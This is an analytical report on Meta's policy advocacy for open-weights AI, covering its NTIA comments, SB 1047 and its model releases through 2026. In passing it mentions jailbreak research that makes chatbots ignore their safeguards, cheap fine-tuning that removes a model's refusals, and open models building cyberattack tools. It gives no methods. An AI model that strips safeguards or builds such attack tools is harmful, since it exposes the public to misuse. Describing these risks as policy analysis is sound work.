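# Meta's US policy advocacy for open-weights AI: the NTIA comments and SB 1047

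## Open weights, Meta's stake in them, and the two decisions of 2024

In 2024 Meta argued in two US proceedings that AI developers should stay free to publish their models for anyone to download. A federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), was preparing advice for President Biden on such releases, and California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models. The NTIA advised against restrictions for the time being and California's governor vetoed the bill, so Meta got the result it wanted both times. Many others wanted the same result, so Meta's influence on the decisions is hard to measure.

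### What a download hands over

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well, and from then on they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training is the expensive part, and a person who has the weights can skip it, as NTIA (2024) noted when it invited public comments. Some models are also small enough to run on a home computer. Muse Glimmer, a model Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion weights, which would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta's engineers reduced that to less than 20 gigabytes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), so the model runs on a single consumer graphics card.

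Most people use hosted models such as ChatGPT, which run on a company's servers. The company can filter what goes in and out, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and change or withdraw the model overnight. It has none of these controls over someone who downloads the weights. That person can run the model offline, where nobody else sees the data or requests. They can also fine-tune it, which means changing the weights by training the model further on new data. A hospital might do this to teach a model its own terminology, and someone else might do it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. The NTIA mentioned both kinds of use in its invitation to comment. In its comment to the agency, Meta noted that some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, but said that open weights make the work cheaper and far more flexible.

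Meta gave Muse Spark Open, its largest open release so far, extra safety training before releasing it in October 2026, because the model would have to resist misuse without the filters that surround a hosted system. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the accompanying documentation, in which Meta recommends that people who deploy the model add their own guardrails, though they can choose not to.

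A developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them. It can delete the official download page, but existing copies keep working, and a corrected version helps only those who install it. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop the weights from circulating.

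Both sides in the policy dispute base their arguments on this loss of control. People worried about catastrophic misuse demand care before release because a mistake cannot be repaired afterwards. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, used the same point to oppose SB 1047 in an open letter. It argued that companies have little or no control over a model after someone downloads it, so they should not be held responsible for what others make from it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024).

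### Why "open source" is a disputed name

Meta calls its Llama models open source. The Open Source Initiative maintains the settled definition of that term for ordinary software, under which anyone may use a program for any purpose and get the source code needed to study and change it. The Llama licence does not meet that standard. It forbids certain uses, and under the terms Meta introduced with Llama 2, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release needed separate permission from Meta. Only a few of Meta's largest competitors could reach that threshold. Meta also does not release the training data.

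Meta was open about this in its NTIA filing, where it described the licence as permissive but "not unrestricted" and argued that nobody had yet settled what "open source" should mean for AI. It defended withholding the training data by arguing that people do not need it for fine-tuning and that sharing it carries risks. This defence has some merit, since a startup building a product gets most of what it needs from the weights alone. But by using the name "open source", Meta also benefits from the reputation of ordinary open-source programs. Outsiders can find faults in those programs by reading the source code line by line, which nobody can yet do with billions of weights.

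"Open weights" is the more exact term. It means weights that anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer publishes the data and the training code. The NTIA inquiry covered open weights in this sense.

### The two calendars

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, told the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. These are large general models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. The department's NTIA published its request for comments in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February, closed the comment period on 27 March and issued its report on 30 July. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 and the state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation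 for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The legislature gave final approval in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

### Why Meta gave Llama away

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024, a week before the NTIA report and while SB 1047 was pending in the State Assembly. The letter accompanied Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights and was Meta's most capable model at the time.

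Much of the letter is about the public good, but Zuckerberg also openly described how Meta would benefit. He had spent years building apps under rules that Apple set for its phones, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor again for a technology this important. He argued that if outside developers adopted Llama, they would improve the tools around it, chip makers would tune their products for it, and Meta would share in the gains. As a precedent, he cited Meta's published server designs, which suppliers had adopted as a standard, by his account saving the company billions of dollars. He expected to lose little, because rivals were close enough behind that no single release would give them much advantage. Meta also did not rely on selling access to models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

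That last point matters most for judging Meta's advocacy. Meta earns its money from advertising, so a good free model cost it few sales in 2024, while it lowered the price other companies could charge for theirs. A rule that made publishing weights slow or legally risky would have hurt Meta more than almost any other American company, because Llama was the best-known family of open models in the country. This interest does not make Meta's arguments false. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quoted Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who thought Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open models but that only Meta would benefit if everyone came to use its designs.

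The commitment had conditions from the start. In its NTIA filing, four months before the letter, Meta said that not every model should be open and that a release might not make business sense, since training the next generation could cost more than $1 billion. It named models it had already held back, including Audiobox, a speech generator that could help people impersonate others, and a model that decoded images from brain activity.

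### What Meta releases now

Since then Meta has moved from giving away its best model to giving away a good one. These are its main language-model releases:

| Model | Released | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Open | Llama licence |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open | Llama licence |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Meta's own services |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
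| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Closed at release | Meta's own services |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed | Paid access and subscription |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open | Muse Model License |

The change began with a statement in July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that AI beyond human ability would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The NTIA filing had already expressed similar caution, but the statement was a clear retreat from the letter of the year before. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took it as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

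It also came at a bad time for Llama. *Life After Llama* reports that critics had accused Meta of training Llama 4 on data that contained the answers to benchmark tests. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and made its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer. Wang's new laboratory started over, and its first public model, Muse Spark, was proprietary. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow.

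He returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" and that its independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them. Muse Glimmer, a small model, came out the same day. Its licence has no list of forbidden uses and no limit on the size of the companies that can use it, so its terms are more open than Llama's ever were.

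In October 2026, Meta opened the weights of an older model but not those of its most capable ones. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presented the most capable models, which customers reach through the company's API or its coding product. Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, 816 billion in total according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows, and Meta had by then been offering Muse Spark 1.3 for six weeks. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out, Meta would not say whether it would open the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

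Lambert judged Muse Spark Open well ahead of other American open models but still behind the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Its licence is stricter than Glimmer's. Companies must display the words "Built with Muse" on products that use the model, follow a use policy, and negotiate a separate licence if their total revenue exceeds $20 million a month. Lambert adds that these terms also apply to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether anyone may safely use those outputs to train another model. That is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's August essay, which defended this practice, known as distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

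Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Wang cited security and performance as the reasons for keeping the best model closed, and said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology. Kitson sets this beside Zuckerberg's remark that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret. Meta does sell access to Muse Wonder, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. But paying customers cannot run the model on their own machines, retrain it or keep it if Meta withdraws it, and Zuckerberg had promised developers those freedoms in 2024.

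Security may well be part of the explanation, and money probably is too. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business. By October 2026 Meta was selling access and subscriptions, and asking larger companies to reach an agreement with it over its open model. The argument that openness costs Meta nothing therefore no longer holds for its best models.

### How Meta presses its case

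Meta has addressed officials in its own name, in the 48-page NTIA filing and a letter to Wiener about SB 1047. Zuckerberg has made the company's case to a larger audience in public letters. In the 2026 essay, he asked the government to leave open models alone, including Chinese ones, and to loosen the limits on training data and distillation. He paired these requests with a proposal that leading laboratories give the government early versions of new models during training, instead of undergoing a fixed review before release.

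Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with dozens of companies, universities and startups, and its letter against SB 1047 focused on what small developers stood to lose. Trade associations to which Meta belongs, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also opposed the bill. Other critics had their own reasons to oppose it. In June 2024, Bloomberg Law reported that they included partners at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, startup founders and academics such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Opponents' recurring fear was that liability would lead companies like Meta to close their models and leave startups with nothing to build on. Newsom vetoed the bill, but Meta still closed its leading model a year and a half later.

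Meta's lobbying reports do not show how hard it lobbied on open weights. Companies that lobby Congress disclose their total lobbying spending each quarter and list the issues they raised, but not how much they spent on each. Meta's total also covers issues such as privacy, children's safety and taxes.

Meta added election spending to its advocacy about a year after the NTIA report and the veto of SB 1047. In August 2025 it set up a political committee for California races, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. In September it set up a second, the American Technology Excellence Project, to support candidates friendly to the AI industry in other states.

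## Meta's case to the NTIA: judge open weights by the risk they add

The NTIA asked how the risks of releasing weights compare with the risks of keeping them private. Meta argued that officials should count only the risk that a release adds to what people can already do, and that by this measure, responsible releases make the public safer on balance.

### Marginal risk

Meta called its method a "marginal risk analysis" and compared the risks of open models with those of existing technology and of closed models. Reciting facts found in any good library adds little risk beyond existing technology. An open model that writes malware adds little risk beyond closed models only if closed models also write it or attackers can get around their controls.

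The method came from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which appeared the day after the NTIA published its request. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities and non-profits, but one was Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research. Scholars at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) urged the NTIA to use the same test in their own comment, so the agency would have encountered the idea without Meta.

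Kapoor and colleagues break the analysis into six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, estimates the risk without open models, and describes existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. Those six could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk or that open models were safe, though Kapoor and colleagues added that this did not make the studies wrong.

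The same researchers rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. But they called the added risk "considerable" for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a laptop or phone.

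Meta used a different example, phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails to get passwords or install malicious software. Meta wrote that criminals did this long before language models existed, and that an email does damage only when somebody acts on it. The best defences therefore protect the recipient: filters, some built on language models, and logins that require more than a password.

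Meta was right about the defences, but its point about damage is weaker, because a tool that lets one criminal write thousands of convincing emails in an afternoon could produce more victims even if each email works the way phishing always has. Meta gave no data on whether this happens. It also compared AI-written phishing only with earlier phishing, and did not consider whether a criminal gains more from an open model than from a hosted one whose provider can close the account.

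The method can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. Once a model is out, it counts as existing technology, so a slightly better successor adds only slightly more risk. A regulator who accepts each release on those grounds could end up accepting a large total increase in risk without having considered it. The framework from Kapoor and colleagues covers only known dangers and has no way of weighing them against the benefits, and they did not offer it as a complete rule for release decisions.

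### Whether secrecy protects much

Meta argued that closed models were not inherently safer, because it doubted that developers could keep weights secret for long. Weights can leak through poor security, an accidental release or a dishonest employee, and an outsider can train a new model on a closed model's answers. Meta added that open models were catching up and would "match, and exceed" closed ones.

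Meta's evidence was thin. It cited an arrest over AI trade secrets taken from Google but did not name the best-known leak of weights, that of its own first LLaMA model. To show that open models were catching up, it said that Llama 2 beat GPT-3, a model from 2020, on many benchmarks. On a composite of four benchmarks compiled by SemiAnalysis, Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open model closed that gap until Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The NTIA had asked how long open models take to catch up. Meta replied that nobody could give a general estimate, then discussed how hard models are to deploy.

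In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that the lag might grow. Withers pointed out that some laboratories might no longer be able to afford training near the frontier, that leading ones had stopped publishing their methods, and that the best training data was becoming private. The French company Mistral had just withheld the weights of its best model after releasing those of earlier flagships.

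Meta's forecast has been more accurate so far, though open models have not overtaken closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of model capability.

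*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see or train on. Public scores may therefore understate how far open models lag.

On these figures, withholding a leading model's weights delays general access to its abilities by three to ten months. Meta treated that kind of delay as having little value. It helps a good deal if defenders use the time to fix the weaknesses the model can attack, but very little otherwise.

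The argument was also somewhat circular in 2024. Withers named Meta in particular as a company committed to releasing powerful models, so open models were catching up partly because Meta kept releasing them. A limit on releases would have slowed the trend that Meta cited as a reason against limits. This objection is weaker now because the open models closest to the frontier come from Chinese companies that an American rule on releases would not bind.

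### Whether outside scrutiny makes models safer

Only the developer of a closed model can examine it fully, whereas open weights let regulators, academics and hobbyists look for faults. For example, Meta said, researchers had tricked its chatbot BlenderBot 2 into remembering false information, and the company made the next version more resistant. Developers using Llama 2 had also reported dozens of bugs and suggestions, which led to changes in later models. A letter on open-weight models published by Microsoft (2026) makes the same case and adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

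Meta also cited the record of open-source software, crediting the open-source community with finding and fixing the security flaws Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown. The last two are odd examples, since they were flaws in processors from companies such as Intel, not in open-source programs.

Withers accepted that access to weights helps research but thought the comparison with software was misleading, partly because nobody can read weights the way programmers read source code. Even a well-understood weakness in a model may be hard to remove. And while users of a program want its faults repaired, someone who misuses a model wants its safeguards to fail and can keep an old copy in which they do.

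One study Meta cited shows how scrutiny of open models can help researchers find real weaknesses and also help attackers practise. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues devised text that makes chatbots ignore their safeguards. Meta cited the work as evidence that the controls on closed models can fail. Kapoor and colleagues list it among the research that open weights made possible, because attacks developed on open models also worked on closed ones.

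### Whether American limits would hand the field to others

Meta said the most severe risk was that the United States would restrict open models while other countries did not. Developers around the world would then build on foreign models, some shaped by censorship, and the US would lose its influence over standards. Meta named competing models from Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba in China, and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates. As a warning, it cited 5G, where unclear American rules on dealing with Huawei had discouraged US companies from helping to write the standards.

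Withers replied that open weights do not favour the country that publishes them, because anyone can download them and countries with weaker models gain the most. The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China to hinder the training of large models there, but a Chinese laboratory can get around this by downloading an American model. Chinese laboratories had already used Llama's design to train their own models. Withers saw some value in keeping rivals dependent on American technology, however, and suggested that the US might encourage the spread of models at or slightly above the Chinese level while discouraging the spread of the most advanced ones.

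Two years later, the dependence has partly reversed. The timeline of important open releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) has eleven entries between December 2024 and August 2026. Ten are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on American companies using such models, examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one version handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

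The report gives mostly commercial reasons. Chinese models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and the committees found no American open model that could compete on price and performance. They also blamed Chinese state support, and said that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. If the claim about fraudulent accounts is correct, it supports Meta's warning that outsiders can copy a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights.

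These events only partly confirm Meta's claim that American limits would leave a gap for others to fill. Meta was right that foreign developers were eager to supply open models and that the world, including American companies, would use them. But the gap opened even though the US imposed no limits on releasing weights. American laboratories mostly chose not to publish their best models, and Meta itself closed its leading model in April 2026. Limits might well have opened the gap sooner or made it wider, but the events since 2024 cannot settle that, because the US never tried them.

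The committees' remedies go beyond leaving developers alone. They include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

### Computing power and missing tests

The 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training to identify the models of most concern. Meta called computing power a poor proxy for risk, arguing that the same amount of computing gets cheaper every year and that a small model fine-tuned for a specific purpose could be more dangerous than a large general one.

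The threshold was high for the time. Training Llama 2 took 3.3 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, according to figures that Kapoor and colleagues quote. An A100 performs at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so the total was no more than 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

Meta's criticism is partly fair, but computing power has a practical advantage over every alternative because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It also tracks ability to some extent, since Withers identified spending on training as the largest driver of progress. If small fine-tuned models can be dangerous, the sensible response is to examine more models, since open weights make fine-tuning easy.

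Meta also opposed binding tests for the time being. It said researchers did not yet agree on how to measure many of the risks, so a law would lock in unreliable measures, and different authorities would probably choose different ones. It was open to standard thresholds once the tests had matured.

But Meta needed the same tests. A company that cannot measure marginal risk reliably cannot know that a release adds little of it, and it cannot undo a bad release the way a government can repeal a bad regulation. The central question is who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is poor. Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence of significant added risk before governments acted. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) urged the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

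### Meta's concessions and its safety evidence

Meta conceded several points that its opponents could use. It acknowledged that the developer of an open model cannot send out patches as software makers do. It knew of no technical method for regaining control of released weights that could withstand a determined and well-funded adversary. It also accepted that a skilled developer could remove the safeguards and that not every model should be open.

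The comparison with closed models is supposed to weigh this loss of control. Meta's answer was to find and reduce the dangers before release, and to use outside reports to improve later models. This approach depends heavily on the quality of the checks before release.

More than 350 people red-teamed Llama 2, meaning they tried to make it misbehave. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, and probed subjects such as human trafficking and unqualified medical advice. Meta separately tested whether the model could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It also entered Llama 2 in a public exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference, where more than 2,500 people attacked models from several companies.

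This was a serious effort, but the filing gives only its size and scope, not its results. Meta also didn't report how much more an attacker could do with Llama 2 than with a search engine or a closed model, which is the comparison it wanted the government to make. Its account doesn't show that the testers first fine-tuned the model to remove its safeguards, as a determined attacker would.

Meta did hold back some models, such as the speech generator Audiobox, and in doing so it applied a stricter standard than it proposed for phishing. Impersonation, like phishing, is an old crime, and a cloned voice does no damage until somebody believes it. Meta still considered the risk of impersonation serious enough to limit access to a small group of researchers.

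### A test from 2026

The clearest recent comparison between an open model and a closed one is in hacking. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI company reported that the newest open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The company said it was as capable as Mythos Preview, a closed American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee does not name the company, which may have a commercial reason to stress the danger of an open rival. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, also identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open model yet at cyber tasks.

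By Meta's own method, this release added considerable risk. The closed model was about as capable, but only selected users had access to it. Anyone can download the open model, and the committee estimates that removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars.

The risk that an open model adds to existing technology is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October 2026 with Zhipu's GLM 5.3. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that users had not yet received, and the model used them to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. The experiment shows real ability, but it does not measure how much the model adds because there was no comparison group of skilled people using older tools. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk as low for a related task, finding flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep better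 access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The second assumption is less secure if attackers can exploit a published fix before users receive it.

Actual damage is the hardest to trace. The committee cites break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Nobody has shown whether the attacker would have failed without it.

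The same reasoning is more favorable to Meta's latest release, Muse Spark Open. It trails GLM 5.3, which anyone could already download, so it probably adds little that attackers lacked. A marginal-risk standard is harder to meet for the first developer to release a model with a new ability than for those who follow.

### What Meta asked for

Meta ended with seven recommendations. It asked the government to restrict open models as little as possible and to focus on the responsible development of all models, open or closed. It wanted common standards for assessing risk, with NIST identifying the threats and developing the tests, and adequate funding for the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body for testing advanced models. It also wanted the institute to work closely with its counterparts abroad. Finally, it asked the government to promote open models in foreign and trade policy and to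 protect American companies from foreign demands for access to their models.

Meta's remaining request was for bipartisan federal legislation that would set the same standards across the country and avoid a patchwork of state laws. This was in slight tension with its warning against a "rush to regulate". Meta wanted the law to build on AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House and on standards still being developed, and it wanted rules to focus on how people use models. It named no state bill, but SB 1047 had been introduced seven weeks before the comment period closed.

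## The NTIA's recommendation and federal policy since

On 30 July 2024, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to watch for signs of danger and be ready to restrict later models. This was less than Meta had asked for. Less than six months later, a new president revoked the order that had commissioned the report. Federal policy on open weights has since moved closer to Meta's position than the NTIA's recommendation was.

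### Restrict, monitor or promote

The NTIA compared three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while building the ability to respond, and accepting or even promoting openness.

Restriction could mean banning the publication of some weights, controlling their export, or requiring developers to widen access in stages as they learn about the risks. Supporters hoped to keep models trained on biological data away from would-be weapon makers and to stop rival states from building on American work. The NTIA objected that outside researchers would lose access to weights they need, that investment might move abroad, and that other countries could publish similar models anyway. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

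Promotion could mean subsidies and favourable purchasing rules, or leaving developers alone. This approach would burden developers least and help small businesses and academics, but the NTIA thought it would leave the government less able to understand new risks or prepare remedies for them.

The NTIA chose monitoring mainly because the evidence did not show that restrictions were justified, or that they never would be. A ban would also stop researchers from gathering the evidence needed to decide. Monitoring would take public money and burden small companies, and the agency conceded that a badly run programme might not reduce the risks much.

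The NTIA acknowledged a weakness in this reasoning. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof of danger may come only after an irreversible release. The agency said its report gave "relatively little insight" into future models.

### How monitoring was supposed to work

The NTIA proposed to get around this problem by studying closed models. Open models will probably match the abilities of today's best closed models within months or years, so tests of closed models can serve as an early warning. The agency called this lag the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it, since a restriction works best if it is imposed before any open model has the ability in question.

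The plan had three steps. First, the government would collect evidence. For each risk, it would choose indicators, set thresholds and prepare possible responses. It would also standardise testing, compel audits of some closed models where the law allowed, and decide which open models needed testing before release. Second, it would compare the indicators with the thresholds. Third, it would consider acting if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits.

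An appendix illustrates this with a model that helps someone build a weapon. Officials would ask how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a specialised master's degree could succeed using materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If an average person could succeed even with heavily regulated materials, the appendix lists only restricting the models. The NTIA offered these combinations as an example of the method, not as proposed rules.

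At its strictest, the government could bar all public access to a model, including hosted access. It could also allow hosted access but forbid publication of the weights, require a licence before release, or make download platforms remove restricted models. The NTIA said such limits should require "significant evidence of risk". It expected other measures to work better in many cases, such as controls on dangerous materials or the better phishing filters that Meta had also recommended.

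The plan needed an institution that did not yet exist. The NTIA wrote that the government lacked "the capacity to monitor and effectively respond to many of the risks". Officials would also have only the lag between closed and open models in which to find a danger, assess it and get a restriction into force. One commenter, the Center for AI Policy, put that lag at about a year and a half in 2024. By late 2026, estimates ranged from three to ten months.

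### What Meta got

Most of Meta's requests were general enough for the NTIA to accept at least in part:

| Meta's request | The NTIA's advice | Did Meta get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict open models as little as possible | No restrictions for now, but keep the option | Partly |
| Stress their value to the economy, security and foreign policy | Benefits listed beside risks, including military use by rival states | Partly |
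| Set common standards for assessing risk | Standard tests and audits, compulsory where appropriate | Yes, with compulsion added |
| Look at all models, open or closed | Monitor both | Yes |
| Fund the AI Safety Institute | Build up federal expertise in general | Mostly |
| Lead international cooperation and promote open models abroad | Lead diplomacy on open models | Yes |
| Pass a federal law to avoid a patchwork of state rules | No such recommendation | No |

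The NTIA kept open the option to restrict weights later, which was the largest part of its position that Meta had not asked for. In its fact sheet on the report, the NTIA (2024) limited its advice to "currently available systems", so developers of more capable models had no assurance that their weights would remain unrestricted. Meta had urged the government to minimise limits on open source, with no end date. It cited the export controls on encryption in early web browsers, which it called counterproductive and which the government largely abandoned. The NTIA named export-control law as one possible basis for restricting weights.

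Meta wanted standard thresholds to guide companies in deciding whether to release a model, while the NTIA wanted thresholds for deciding when the government should step in.

Both judged open models by marginal risk, but the NTIA also compared them with the open models already in circulation. Under that comparison, risk could build up over successive releases. The agency partly guarded against this by warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

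Meta still benefited, because the NTIA put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, and nobody could yet meet it. Opponents of SB 1047 could use the advice immediately, and Representative Zoe Lofgren cited it against the bill. But the NTIA advised waiting for evidence on the assumption that somebody would look for it. If nobody does, "not at this time" could become permanent policy without anyone having decided that it should.

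### How much of the report came from Meta

The NTIA (2024) received 332 written comments. Its report has 286 endnotes, and two of them cite Meta's comment.

One note supports the statement that commenters generally agreed on the marginal-risk approach. It quotes 17 commenters, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce, the consumer group Public Knowledge and health-security researchers at Johns Hopkins University. It also cites a joint letter from civil society groups and the paper by Kapoor and colleagues that set out the approach.

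The other concerns how soon open models match closed ones. The NTIA cites Meta as a dissenter for its view that nobody could give a general estimate. Other commenters gave estimates, including the company Unlearn.AI, which put the lag at six months to a year. The agency then went against Meta by recommending that the government track the gap.

The NTIA cites other sources far more often, including Kapoor and colleagues in more than a dozen notes and the comment from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, in about a dozen. Joelle Pineau's part in the Kapoor paper gave Meta a small, indirect role in the argument.

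Citations are a rough measure of influence, since officials can adopt an argument without crediting it. The NTIA also held public events and spoke to interested parties. Still, many people without Meta's commercial interest were telling the NTIA similar things. MLCommons, an engineering group whose safety working group includes developers of both open and closed models, asked it to preserve developers' ability to release weights. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote that responsibly developed open models were likely to be less prone to harm and misuse, on the whole, than models the public cannot audit. CISA's statement probably influenced the NTIA more than the same point from a company with models to release.

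The most distinctive part of the recommendation resembles the Johns Hopkins comment more than Meta's. The Johns Hopkins researchers opposed immediate export controls on models but wanted the government to prepare them in case biological risks grew. The NTIA would probably have given much the same advice even if Meta had filed nothing.

Meta's models may have mattered more than its arguments, though they provided evidence for both sides. The NTIA cited research in which removing the safeguards from a Llama 2 chat model cost less than $200, and a report that criminals had used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details. It also noted that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several benchmarks, which supported Meta's complaint that fixed numerical thresholds go out of date.

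The agency also warned that a company might publish a model to make its own technology the standard and push out competitors. In a note, it quoted a comment from the American Civil Liberties Union and two other groups, which feared that large developers would abandon their commitment to openness once they had benefited from it. Meta closed its leading model less than two years later, although this does not prove that it had planned to.

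### After the 2023 order

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The NTIA's report was advice and contained nothing to repeal, but the agency had been counting on parts of the order. It had described the order's requirement that developers of the largest models share safety test results as a first step in collecting evidence. It had also wanted the government to continue the order's programme for hiring AI specialists.

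The government does some of the monitoring the NTIA recommended. The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested individual models, including Chinese open ones. But the government does not appear to have published the central part of the NTIA's plan, a list of risks with thresholds and prepared responses. Without that list, there is no agreed response to a finding like NIST's on the hacking ability of Zhipu's model.

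The new administration asked the public what should go into its AI plan. In its March 2025 comment, Meta again presented open models as a way to stay ahead of China. It also asked the government to declare that training on publicly available data is fair use under copyright law, and it was among the companies seeking relief from state AI laws.

The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, encouraged open models, described them as potential global standards, and left developers to decide whether to release weights. It assigned the NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt them. This was close to the policy of promoting open models that the agency had considered and rejected a year earlier, though the plan kept national-security testing of leading models. The plan included arguments Meta had made, but by then others were making them too. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released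 a strong open model in January 2025, and policymakers needed little lobbying to worry about losing ground to China.

Meta's request for one national standard proved harder to satisfy. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The administration then proposed in the Action Plan to steer federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the order was much weaker than the legislation Meta had wanted.

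### The 2026 exemption for open weights

In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government access certain advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration settled the details in early August. Only closed American models with leading cybersecurity and hacking abilities would go to the government for testing, while American companies' open models would be exempt, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report based on people familiar with the plan.

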